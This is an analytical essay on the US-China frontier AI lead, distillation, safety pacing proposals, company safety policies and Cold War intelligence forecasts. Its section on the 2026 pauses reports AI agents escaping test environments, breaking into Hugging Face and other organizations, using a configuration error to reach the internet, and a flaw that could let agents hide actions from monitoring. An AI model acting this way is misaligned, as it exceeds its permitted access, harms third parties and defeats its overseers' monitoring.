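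Leads among the top companies have also been short. Epoch AI reports that GPT-4 stayed first on its index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and that no model since has stayed first for much more than three months. Sometimes the next leading model came from the same company, so a change in first place doesn't always mean a rival caught up.

Arbel and Tokson accept that some technological leads last for decades, such as those in stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips. Both depend on factories, enormous investment and skills that are hard to write down. AI is only partly like these, because its methods spread easily but the chips to run them don't. They argue that the American lead rested largely on chips and money until o1's new method moved the contest to algorithms, where Chinese companies could innovate.

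Amodei expected this effect to be brief because the leaders would soon spend far more on the new kind of training. SemiAnalysis estimates that post-training, the stage in which models learn to reason, will account for about 55% of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined computing by late 2026, up from about 5% in early 2024. The lag of six to eight months in 2026 is longer than the time R1 took to follow o1, which is also consistent with his expectation.

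A leader can speed up its rival through leakage, but may still get further ahead. Suppose China can only copy what leaks from the United States, and takes seven months to do so. When American progress is 14 points a year on the Epoch index, the American lead is about 8 points. If American progress doubled to 28 points a year, Chinese progress would double seven months later. The lag would still be seven months, but the lead would grow to about 16 points.

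Suppose the Americans halve their pace to 7 points a year. If China depends entirely on copying, it also slows down after seven months and then stays about 4 points behind. If it can continue at 14 points a year without copying, it closes the 8-point gap in about 14 months. China is probably somewhere between these extremes, because its companies both copy and invent. Amodei's rule that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead is therefore strictest when a rival can progress without copying them.

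A leading company could reduce leakage by keeping its best model private and using it to build the next one, since outsiders can't distill a model they can't query. Arbel and Tokson doubt that even this would give a lasting lead. They expect hardware, industrial capacity and electricity to become the limiting factors, and they think spies could break into AI companies more easily than into secret nuclear sites.

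The next few Chinese releases may show how much their makers depend on American models. Anthropic described stronger defenses against distillation in October 2026, and DeepSeek is reportedly having trouble with such defenses. A longer lag in 2027 would suggest that distillation had mattered a good deal. But the rules on renting chips tightened at about the same time, so it will be hard to tell which change caused the longer lag.

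## Which other Chinese strengths and aims are taken for a lead?

Someone can accept that China's best models are months behind and still believe the country is winning, because it has so many engineers, power stations and factories. Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research group GovAI, examines six such beliefs, which she calls the "but China" bundle because people use them to argue against regulating AI in the United States. Some people expect China's talent, electricity and data to give it better models soon. Others think commercial success, popular open-weight models and adoption across the economy will matter more than having the best models.

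### Talent, electricity and data

Stories about Chinese talent often feature people who returned from the United States, such as Yang Zhilin, who runs Moonshot, and Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist. Qian cites research that followed 100 AI researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 still did in 2025. Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth of what American ones do and have fewer chips for experiments. Qian concludes that talent does not matter much for pacing, because even a brain drain would be too slow to change who leads during a slowdown.

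Her figure covers only people who had already left China, not those who never leave. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* reports that more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degrees in China, and that more and more of them stay there to work. China could therefore be keeping its new graduates while failing to win back the older ones. Qian also points out that at the end of 2025 DeepSeek had only a twentieth as many staff as Anthropic. But DeepSeek still got within months of the frontier, so headcount is a poor guide to what a laboratory can do.

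Her conclusion still looks right in the short run, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts the computing power of the top American laboratories at roughly 16 times that of the Chinese ones, even counting chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States. Qian objects that China has less electricity per person and that industry uses almost two-thirds of the supply. The per-person figure matters little, since a data center needs spare power in one place. Her argument about chips is stronger. Cheap power helps China run less efficient chips, but it cannot make up for the advanced chips and memory that China lacks. She concludes that electricity doesn't matter much for pacing either.

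Some argue that China's surveillance system and half-closed internet give it training data that Americans can't get. Qian replies that Chinese-language material makes up only about 1.1% of web content. Platforms such as WeChat also block outside crawlers, and Chinese companies have little reason to share data with each other. Laboratories in both countries therefore do most of their pre-training on the same, mostly Western, internet.

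Pre-training also makes up a much smaller share of the work than it used to. SemiAnalysis estimates that its share of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined computing will fall from 67% in early 2024 to 7% by late 2026. Later training needs specialized material, such as practice tasks that a program can grade. Footage from street cameras is no substitute for this material when training a model to repair software. According to Qian, China's industry for producing such material is at a very early stage. ChinaTalk reports that datasets and practice tasks often sell for far less a few months after American laboratories first buy them. Buying later at lower prices helps China follow closely but not lead.

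### Sales, downloads and adoption targets

China is behind the US by most commercial measures. 80,000 Hours reports that China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. ByteDance's chatbot has about 380 million users a month, while ChatGPT has more than twice as many a week.

China's commercial advantage is the low price of its models. Choyleva's *China is betting on spreading AI* cites an estimate by Artificial Analysis that DeepSeek's V4-Flash costs $0.03 per benchmark test, compared with $3.16 for Claude Fable 5. But V4-Flash is an unusually cheap model and Fable 5 is one of the strongest, so comparing them doesn't show how much models of the same quality cost in each country. The advantage may shrink as Chinese models improve. Irene Zhang observes in ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* that Kimi K3 costs more than earlier Chinese open models, though still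 less than the American frontier models.

China does lead in open-weight models. The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025* reports Stanford researchers' figures for Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. In the year to August 2025, Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of downloads and American developers for 15.8%. The lead in downloads was narrow, but 63% of newly adapted models on the site in September 2025 were based on Chinese models. A year later the share was roughly 70%, according to Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*.

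Some of this use is in countries allied with the United States. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that Rakuten AI 3.0, which the Japanese government helped fund, turned out to be an adaptation of DeepSeek V3.

These figures leave out the strongest American models, because nobody can download them. Popularity of this kind also does little for frontier capability in the short run, because a company that runs a free model on its own machines may never pay the developer or send back data that would help improve it.

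The best-known numbers on China's AI adoption are targets. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a directive called AI Plus. Digital Watch's *China sets 10-year targets for mass AI adoption* reports that the directive sets targets of 70% of the population using AI by 2027 and 90% by 2030, and an "intelligent society" by 2035. The first target means nearly a billion people regularly using AI services or devices, which China could achieve with the models it already has.

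In *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?*, Carnegie's Matt Sheehan finds the plan's goals ambitious but its suggestions for data, computing and talent vague and mostly familiar. Experts cited in the Jamestown Foundation's *‘AI +’ Initiatives Multiply After Years of Experimentation* call existing efforts to combine AI with other industries superficial. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, notes that local governments are short of cash and many AI companies are struggling to make a profit. MERICS also prefers output per worker to the number of robots as a measure.

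### The case for the long run

Many analysts agree that American models are the best but still think China could win. According to *China Is Running a Different AI Race* (Osaji, 2026), Beijing thinks a country could dominate AI without having the strongest model, so it favors models that are cheap, open-weight and easy to export.

The economist Choyleva makes the fullest argument, which is that once a capable model is cheap enough, companies can put it into factories, delivery networks and thousands of routine business processes. Her example is a robot on a pig farm in Hebei that vaccinates pigs without a needle and succeeds 93.3% of the time. Work like this needs an enormous, reliable supply of good-enough chips rather than the best ones. In late July 2026 a state-backed company in Shanghai reportedly began producing China's first home-grown immersion lithography machines. These machines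 print chips and are one step below the most advanced kind, which China cannot buy.

Wide adoption of Chinese models could also affect the frontier. Wu (2026), in *Are the US' AI models better than China's?*, thinks cheap Chinese models are reducing profit margins on premium AI. If customers stop paying high prices for the best models, American companies will have less money to train the next ones. Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, similarly warns that the American strategy of betting on frontier models could be losing ground to a cheaper alternative.

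Electricity could matter more in the long run too. Arbel and Tokson expect power and industrial capacity to become limits on AI, and think China may have an advantage in both. *China's Not the Problem. We Are* (2026) summarizes the analyst Chan's argument that China can build faster because American data centers face local opposition, slow permits and long waits for grid connections. If Chinese factories learn to make enough good chips, Qian's main objection to the electricity argument will no longer apply.

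This case is plausible, and it is largely compatible with Qian's verdicts, because she asks what could change during a slowdown, while Choyleva considers the whole economy over many years. But China has not yet shown that wide adoption makes its economy much more productive. Transformer's *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire* describes how local governments could waste money by competing to build the same things. Choyleva herself says that the precision, speed and reliability of the new lithography machines are still unproven.

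If price and adoption decide the contest, American laboratories have little reason to hurry, because releasing a frontier model a few months earlier won't win it.

### What Beijing and the laboratories say they want

In its 2017 AI plan, China aimed to become a global leader in AI by 2030, according to the United States Studies Centre's *Intelligent everything*. Lin (2026), in *Forged in a Knife Fight*, says the plan comes up in practically every congressional briefing on the subject.

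Johnson (2025), writing for the Jamestown Foundation, argues that the same plan made general intelligence a core research goal. The plan lists theory for "data-driven general artificial intelligence" and systems with "strong generalization capabilities". The second phrase is weak evidence, because engineers use it for any system that handles cases missing from its training data. The first suggests that the state was interested in AGI as early as 2017, but listing a research topic is a much smaller commitment than setting up a program with a budget and a deadline.

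Beijing's priorities have also changed several times since then. The Carnegie Endowment describes heavy investment and light regulation until early 2020, then a crackdown on technology companies until late 2022. After that, the government loosened its rules to help the economy, and DeepSeek's success in 2025 opened a new period of faster adoption and uncertainty. The crackdown is hard to reconcile with Chan's argument that one-party rule gives China a continuity of policy that the United States cannot match.

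China's AI Plus plan is mainly about using AI. DGA Group's *China’s AI Plus Plan Highlights Role of Government in Supporting Private Sector* (2025) says Beijing sees AI as a way to offset labor shortages and support health care, elder care and education.

In July 2026 Xi Jinping spoke for the first time at China's main AI conference, in Shanghai. He promised to support open-source models, according to The Straits Times' *As the US ups the stakes on AI*. He said that AI must always remain "under human control", as translated in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*.

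But when Amodei called for pacing that September, the state newspaper China Daily dismissed the idea as a "self-serving bid for profit". Trivium's Kendra Schaefer thinks China takes the risks of AI seriously but refuses to accept that its own progress is the problem. If so, Beijing could regulate AI strictly at home and still reject an American proposal to slow down.

Company leaders can be more ambitious than the government. In its technical report on V3, DeepSeek named AGI as its ultimate goal. In June 2026 Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, told Elon Musk on X that China would match Anthropic's powerful Claude Mythos before the end of the year. Selina Xu, a researcher on Chinese AI, was too sweeping when she said on the Center for Humane Technology's podcast, *Your Undivided Attention*, that Chinese companies "aren't trying to build AGI" but to make a profit. DeepSeek, at least, says it is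 trying to build AGI, and a company can want both AGI and profit.

### Is the Chinese state sprinting?

American officials often talk as if the United States were in an AI race with China. Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) plays clips in which Interior Secretary Doug Burgum says the country cannot lose "the AI arms race", although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says China is "trailing substantially". The host of The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI* describes policy discussions, including with technical staff at leading laboratories, in which people assumed that China would never slow down.

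The way China uses its chips is good evidence against a crash program on the scale Belfield means by a "sprint". One guest on *Your Undivided Attention* reasoned that a government with about five million leading chips and plans for a Manhattan Project would probably concentrate the chips in a few places, not tell local officials all over the country to start deploying AI. A smaller secret project could still coexist with AI Plus.

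Beijing has accepted regulatory delays to AI models, which also suggests that it has not been in a hurry. Sheehan said in *China's Mythos Moment*, a ChinaTalk podcast episode, that Chinese companies held back models for three to six months in 2023 while regulators wrote rules for generative AI. Companies still have to run many tests, mostly on political and social content. But the longest delays came before DeepSeek's success, and Beijing may care more about speed now.

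The money is partly private too. *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026) reports that DeepSeek was raising at least $12 billion in October 2026, with backing from the technology company Tencent. A sum that large shows that DeepSeek and its investors are serious, but not that the state is directing them.

Johnson makes the best-documented case that China has a state-led effort, but it rests mainly on official wording. The evidence against one is stronger because it concerns what the government and companies have done. But intentions can change quickly. ChinaTalk considers it plausible that Beijing would restrict access to a Chinese model as capable as Mythos, or even keep it entirely within laboratories and ministries.

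Outsiders might be slow to notice, because AI is harder to count than missiles. But Sarah Kreps suggests in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that governments could track computing power and energy use, which would make a very large program hard to hide.

### Which judgements repeat the mistake of the 1950s?

People treat a plan as a fact when they cite the 2030 ambition as evidence that China is ahead, or quote the 70% target as if 70% of Chinese people already used AI. Qian describes this habit as mistaking ambitions for achievements and resources for useful capabilities.

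Arguments based on China's electricity supply and number of graduates go wrong when they treat what China could do as what it has done. Early forecasts of Soviet missiles made the same mistake. The New York Times ran an essay by Kyle Chan under the headline "In the Future, China Will Be Dominant, the U.S. Will Be Irrelevant". Chan was comparing where the two countries were heading, but the headline made the outcome sound settled.

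The claim about open-weight models is different, because the models exist and anyone can count the downloads. It becomes an error only when someone mistakes popularity for a lead at the frontier. Choyleva also avoids the 1950s mistake, since she presents wide adoption as a bet China is making and says what could still go wrong.

People who doubt that China is racing can make the opposite mistake, by treating a shortage of chips as a lack of ambition. According to a summary of Interesting Times' *The U.S. and China Are Not In An A.I. Race*, China was slow to buy Nvidia chips even after the United States relaxed some controls, apparently because it wanted to develop its own. The Soviets probably made a similar choice in about 1958, when they waited for a better missile, and their large build-up began about seven years later.

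## Has fear of Chinese progress cut into AI safety work?

Nobody has documented an AI company dropping a safety test because it thought a Chinese rival was closer than it was. Companies have sped up after a Chinese release, cut testing under competitive pressure, or written policies that depend on what their rivals do. In most of these cases, the competitor was American or the company did not name one.

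### After DeepSeek's R1

The best evidence that a Chinese model hurried an American company is Altman's promise in January 2025 to bring some OpenAI releases forward. He was responding to R1, so we do not have to infer the cause from the dates. But he did not say which releases, or whether OpenAI would drop anything to make them earlier.

OpenAI probably didn't rush out its reasoning model o3-mini in reply to R1, even though it released the model on 31 January, eleven days after R1. On 17 January, before R1 appeared, Altman had thanked outside safety researchers for testing o3-mini and said it would ship in about two weeks. Other products may have come out early, but there is no public evidence that they lost testing time.

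R1 seems to have surprised Anthropic less. Amodei told ChinaTalk soon afterwards that his company had been tracking DeepSeek for over a year as probably the most capable Chinese developer. He concluded that export controls on chips had become even more important. He was arguing for slowing China down, which took no time away from Anthropic's testing.

### Shorter tests at OpenAI

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply cut the time for safety tests. Staff and outside groups now had days to examine a new model, and some had less than a week for o3. Testers of GPT-4 had six months before its release in 2023, and one of them told the newspaper that they found some dangerous capabilities only two months into the work. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them.

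This is the clearest report of a shrinking safety margin, and the newspaper's anonymous sources blamed competition. But the rivals the newspaper named were all American (Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI). OpenAI may also have been worried about DeepSeek, which had released R1 less than three months earlier, but only the timing suggests this.

Domestic competition alone could produce a fast race. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three companies competing for a commercial prize, with no foreign rival. In the model, they take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. With a common limit on the share of computing power they spend on research, they would take 69 months. Gan took the 18 months from an existing scenario and adjusted the strength of competition until the model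 reproduced it, so the result does not prove that competition sets the pace of real companies.

### Safety policies that depend on competitors

Also in April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets out which safeguards its models need. OpenAI may now adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had really changed and check that the adjustment would not meaningfully add to them. It also promised to announce the change and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

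The clause applies to developers from any country. Only a system that a rival has released can trigger it, so a mistaken belief about a secret Chinese program would not be enough. An open-weight model with safeguards as weak as Kimi K3's might trigger it. OpenAI would then be reacting to a real product, though it could still overestimate the product's danger.

Anthropic's policy leaves more room for a mistaken estimate to do harm. In February 2026, the company dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. If it overestimated a rival, it might decide its lead was too small and keep training when it could have stopped.

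But the competitor does not have to be Chinese, and Anthropic's closest rivals are American. If OpenAI is a few weeks behind, a better estimate of Moonshot's or DeepSeek's progress would not change Anthropic's decision. The policy shows what Anthropic allows itself to do, not that the company has skipped a pause.

Companies and politicians mention China more openly when they argue about laws. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) cites OpenAI's claim that rules on the use of copyrighted material would hurt the United States in its race with China. OpenAI does give China as its reason here, but a copyright rule does little for safety. President Trump revoked his predecessor's order on AI safety on the day DeepSeek released R1, too early for the revocation to be a reaction to the model.

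### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environments and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. In *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, Heath (2026) reported on 18 August that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. The two-week pause covered training that prepared its latest models for release. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August.

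Anthropic found that its models had broken into three organizations during badly configured tests. It announced on 31 August that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

Chinese companies kept releasing models during this period. Kimi K3 came out on 16 July, Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8-Max the same month, and Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, according to ABC News. American alarm about China was then at its highest since the release of R1, and OpenAI slowed down within about a month of headlines claiming that the American lead had gone.

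OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. This time it stopped both training its most capable models and using them internally. It then had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments, and they found previously unknown flaws that let them reach the live internet. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its limits in internal tests.

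Both of OpenAI's training pauses have therefore ended. It is less clear whether Anthropic has restarted everything it stopped. METR and Redwood Research, two groups that evaluate AI safety, said on 22 October that they had found further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

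These pauses are good evidence that Chinese competition does not prevent American companies from stopping when something goes badly wrong. They are weaker evidence about ordinary testing. OpenAI's two training pauses lasted about 25 days in total, a small part of a six-to-eight-month lead, and it launched a new flagship model between them. A company whose agents are breaking into other people's systems also has commercial and legal reasons to stop. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether it would have paused for longer without a Chinese competitor, or without an American one.

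### The lead as a time budget

Amodei came to believe that the whole industry should slow down, partly because of the Hugging Face incident and partly because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with access similar to that of employees, and Anthropic committed to this without waiting for anyone else. Amodei then wants companies in democracies to agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast they advance AI. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, if they can verify that everyone complies.

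Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. Today's models are good subjects for such research. He believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, so the size of the American lead limits any slowdown. If they slow down more than that, the most advanced systems will belong to companies that have not slowed down at all, which he considers a grave danger in itself.

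On this view, a company that misjudges its lead loses either time for safety work or the lead itself. Suppose an American company is eight months ahead of its best Chinese rival but thinks it is only three months ahead. It stops improving its models for three months to work on safety, then resumes, giving up five months of possible safety work. If the company is instead three months ahead but thinks it is eight, it stops for eight months. The rival catches up after three and is five months ahead by the time the company resumes.

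If the company slows down instead of stopping, its lead lasts longer. At half speed, it loses half a month of its lead every month, so an eight-month lead lasts sixteen months and a three-month lead lasts six. A company that has an eight-month lead but believes it has three would give up ten months of slower development. In general, a lead of L months lasts L/(1 − f) months for a company working at a fraction f of full speed.

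Errors of this size are realistic. Chow wrote in July 2026 that the lead had apparently shrunk to weeks, but CAISI's broad tests that month put it at about six months. A company that used the lower figure to decide how long to stop development would have stopped for roughly five months less than the lead allowed, though no company is known to have done so.

Even with a correct estimate, the lead is too short to give Amodei the extra year or two he wants. Six to eight months would cover between a quarter and two-thirds of that time. The rest would have to come from a larger lead or from slower progress in China.

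### Would China slow down too?

The calculation above assumes that the rival keeps the same speed whatever the leader does. A ChinaTalk article disputes this and estimates how much Chinese companies gain by following closely behind American ones.

The estimate starts from work by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, which estimated that the American advantage in computing power should by itself produce a lead of about 13 months and that distillation closes about half of that gap. This fits a measured lag of six or seven months. ChinaTalk also adds about two months to the public lag, because American companies often keep their best models private for longer than Chinese companies do.

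If this is right, an American slowdown would slow China as well. Suppose Chinese companies gain six months by following American ones, and American companies hold back every new model for an extra six months of testing. The Chinese companies would lose about six months of new models to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. Delaying releases would suit safety testing well, but it would not slow the development of more capable models inside American companies.

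Limits on computing power would shrink the American lead but might not eliminate it. The think tank estimates that a sixteenfold computing advantage gives a lead of 13 months, so each halving of that advantage would shorten the lead by a little over three months if every halving has the same effect. If American companies permanently gave up half their research computing, their lead might therefore shrink and then stabilize. But the estimate of how much distillation contributes is based on very little data, including DeepSeek's own experiments with R1.

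Defenses against distillation complicate this argument. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new defenses have cut the data copiers collect by 90 to 99 percent. If that lasts, the American lead should grow, but Chinese progress would depend less on American progress. An American slowdown would then start from a larger lead, and that lead would shrink faster.

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that the lead in months is the wrong thing to worry about. He puts the overall American advantage in AI computing power at about nine to one, and a leading American company's advantage over a Chinese counterpart at about 3.5 to one. He thinks the American company could do research about 1.9 times as fast when both have equally good models. It could therefore let its rival catch up, match the rival's pace with less than a third of its own computing power, and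 spend the rest on safety and security.

Parrack also points out that accidents have already set OpenAI back by weeks or months, through failed training runs, forced pauses and the cancelled release, so a steadier pace might not be slower overall. His argument depends on export controls continuing to work, and he lists this dependence as a possible objection. Estimates of the computing advantage also vary widely. His is 3.5 to one between single companies, while ChinaTalk's is 16 to one between the leading laboratories of each country.

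### How large a lead would be enough?

In Washington, Qian found that nobody could say how large a lead over China would be enough, and better estimates of Chinese progress cannot solve that problem. People there told her that stricter export controls and defenses against distillation would make the United States more comfortable with pacing. She thinks the size of the lead they want depends less on benchmarks than on how threatening China seems, and she fears that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against regulating the speed of AI.

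Amodei's rule sets the longest slowdown he thinks is safe, but it doesn't require anyone to slow down that long. He also wants to keep the lead as large as possible, which is hard to do while using it up by slowing down.

One way to make Qian's objection precise is to suppose that decision-makers want to keep some minimum lead and slow down only for the time they have beyond it. The table uses the earlier example, in which the true lead is eight months and the believed lead is three.

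| Lead they insist on keeping | Slowdown if they believe three months | Slowdown if they know it is eight | Time lost to the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 months | 8 months | 5 months |
| 2 months | 1 month | 6 months | 5 months |
| 5 months | None | 3 months | 3 months |
| 8 months or more | None | None | None |

The error could therefore take away at most the five months in the original example. Officials who just want the largest possible lead belong in the last row.

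President Trump seems to be one of them. In September he rejected calls for a slowdown while saying that the United States was ahead of China. His reason, quoted in *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026), was that "whoever wins AI wins". He did not need to overestimate China to reject a slowdown. Leavy (2026) agreed with him in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

Those who want to widen the lead first have an answer to Qian. Nobody can measure the lead to within a month or two, and China may have unreleased models, so it is sensible to keep a margin, and a larger lead makes it more likely that some time is left over. In a paper from May 2026, Anthropic argues that democracies already have a substantial lead in computing power and mainly need to avoid squandering it. But the case for widening the lead first would be more convincing if its supporters said how large a lead they want and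 what they would do once they had it.

Others doubt that the lead matters as much as Anthropic thinks. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* accuses the company of treating its beliefs about China as religious doctrine and ignoring contrary evidence. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks which capabilities it must lead in, by how much and for how long. He adds that if AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy and alliances, the country that builds it first may not be able to control it.

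Some safety work can go ahead without a larger lead over China. Anthropic agreed to admit outside evaluators regardless of what China does. In September 2026, six American companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. Gan notes that the accord has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI.

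### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The size of the lead would matter less if China slowed down too, but China's commerce ministry reacted badly to Amodei's essay (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). He had also asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and the machines to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centers abroad. The measures that would lengthen an American slowdown could therefore make it harder to get China to join one.

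Later that month, Trump and Xi agreed in Washington to set up a channel for urgent warnings about AI incidents. According to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), they also agreed to start a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which uses Trump's preferred name for AI and was due to meet by November. On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Trump had been reluctant in September to accept new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

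The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes a broader agreement on managing safety than Bessent did. The details of the warning channel were still undecided that day, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*.

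None of this limits how fast either country develops AI. The warning channel could stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack. Sharing ways to test models could improve both countries' tests, but Washington would not learn how good China's unreleased models are unless Beijing also shared its test results.

The competition over chips has continued alongside the talks. The United States tightened its restrictions on advanced AI chips just before the Shenzhen meeting. At the regional summit in the same city, Trump called the United States the world leader in AI and said he would not allow "anything to control or stifle" it, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

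## Is underestimating a rival the worse mistake?

### The first Soviet atomic bomb

On 24 August 1949, CIA analysts repeated their forecast that the Soviet Union would most probably have its first atomic bomb in mid-1953. The Soviets tested one five days later. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces the forecast to October 1946, when the analysts expected a bomb between 1950 and 1953. As they studied the question over the next two years, they moved towards the later end of that range.

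In July 1948 the CIA called mid-1950 the earliest date by which a Soviet bomb was "remotely possible", according to Atomic Archive's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, and even that date was too late. British intelligence predicted January 1951, which was closer than the CIA's main forecast. War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives* reports that General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, expected the Soviets to need 20 years, and that President Truman thought they would "never" match the American achievement.

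The CIA analysts believed the Soviets were short of uranium because prewar geological surveys showed no rich deposits in the Soviet Union. But they had reports from a chemical works at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, which was sending the Soviets 30 tons of purified calcium a month. American factories made only 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium that pure, in such quantities, could only be for extracting uranium metal, and the shipments were enough to produce up to 60 tons of uranium a month. The analysts saw that this pointed to two large plutonium reactors, but they reasoned that the Soviets had too little ore for such a project, so it could not be going well. In fact, the Soviets were mining usable deposits in the Ural Mountains by 1946.

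The analysts also expected the Soviets to take about as long to build a bomb as the Americans had, which made too little allowance for Soviet spies, captured German scientists and the advantage of knowing that a bomb could work. They had good evidence but set it aside because it did not fit their expectations, whereas the missile forecasters of the 1950s lacked evidence and filled the gaps with American ideas of what the Soviets needed.

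The historian Vince Houghton's explanation, as Jackson summarizes it in *Book Review Roundtable*, is that Groves had central control of intelligence on the German bomb, and nobody had the same control over intelligence on the Soviet one. But Groves himself guessed that the Soviets would need 20 years, so it is doubtful that putting him in charge would have helped. Steury suggests that the CIA may have paid too little attention. Of about 80 estimates its analysts wrote between 1946 and 1949, none was specifically about atomic energy.

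The harm from this mistake is harder to judge. The United States had not relied entirely on the forecast. By the spring of 1949 it was running a partial network for detecting Soviet tests, according to the National Security Archive, and officials such as Lewis Strauss of the Atomic Energy Commission wanted such a network to avoid an "atomic Pearl Harbor". But the surprise probably encouraged haste. Later in 1949 the government was considering a crash program for the hydrogen bomb. Belfield notes in *Are you really in a race?* that Oppenheimer, Fermi and other leading physicists strongly opposed it and lost.

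An underestimate can cause haste later, when people correct it all at once. After DeepSeek's release in January 2025, some Americans who had underrated Chinese AI companies began to overrate them.

### Soviet missiles after 1962

In October 1963 American intelligence agencies counted 105 to 120 Soviet ICBM launchers ready for use at regular bases. They expected 205 to 235 by mid-1964 and 400 to 700 by mid-1969, according to *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8–63* (1963), in Foreign Relations of the United States. They thought the Soviets would build at a moderate pace and were not trying to match the United States in numbers.

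The near-term forecast was about right, but the long-term one was far too low. *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (Wohlstetter, 1974) reports that the Soviet Union had roughly 200 ICBMs in 1964–65, 570 in mid-1967 and 720 that October. The Soviet force therefore passed the top of the range forecast for 1969 almost two years early.

Albert Wohlstetter, a nuclear strategist who had worked at RAND, tested the common claim that Americans always overestimated Soviet forces and so raced against themselves. He collected every long-range forecast of Soviet missiles and bombers in the defense secretaries' annual statements from 1962 to 1972 that he could check by mid-1972. He left out short-term forecasts that mostly covered launchers already under construction. That gave him 51 forecasts, each with a high and a low figure.

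| Soviet weapon | Number of forecasts | Forecasts whose midpoint was too high | Average midpoint as a share of the actual force |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICBMs | 11 | 0 | 67% |
| Submarine missiles | 15 | 1 | 74% |
| Heavy bombers | 14 | 1 | 91% |
| Medium bombers | 11 | 0 | 77% |

Even the high end of the forecast range exceeded the actual force only 9 times out of 51. The forecasts look worse still if one excludes the missiles the Americans already knew about at the time, because the Soviets added about three times as many ICBMs as the midpoint predicted. One of the better forecasts, made in February 1962, a few months after the missile gap ended, gave a range of 350 to 650 ICBMs for mid-1967. The actual number was 570.

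These results refute the claim that Americans always overestimated the Soviets, but they are much weaker evidence than 51 independent mistakes would be. Two defense secretaries made the forecasts, all about one country, and many covered overlapping years of the same build-up. A single wrong belief about Soviet aims could have caused most of the errors.

Wohlstetter thinks there was such a belief. Many American strategists held that a couple of hundred missiles were enough to deter an attack, and they assumed the Soviets agreed. In April 1965 McNamara said there was "no indication" that the Soviets wanted a force as large as the American one. Public embarrassment over the missile gap also made people wary of high estimates. When Soviet builders paused, perhaps because of the weather or because a new missile was nearly ready, American officials and commentators said the program was levelling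 off.

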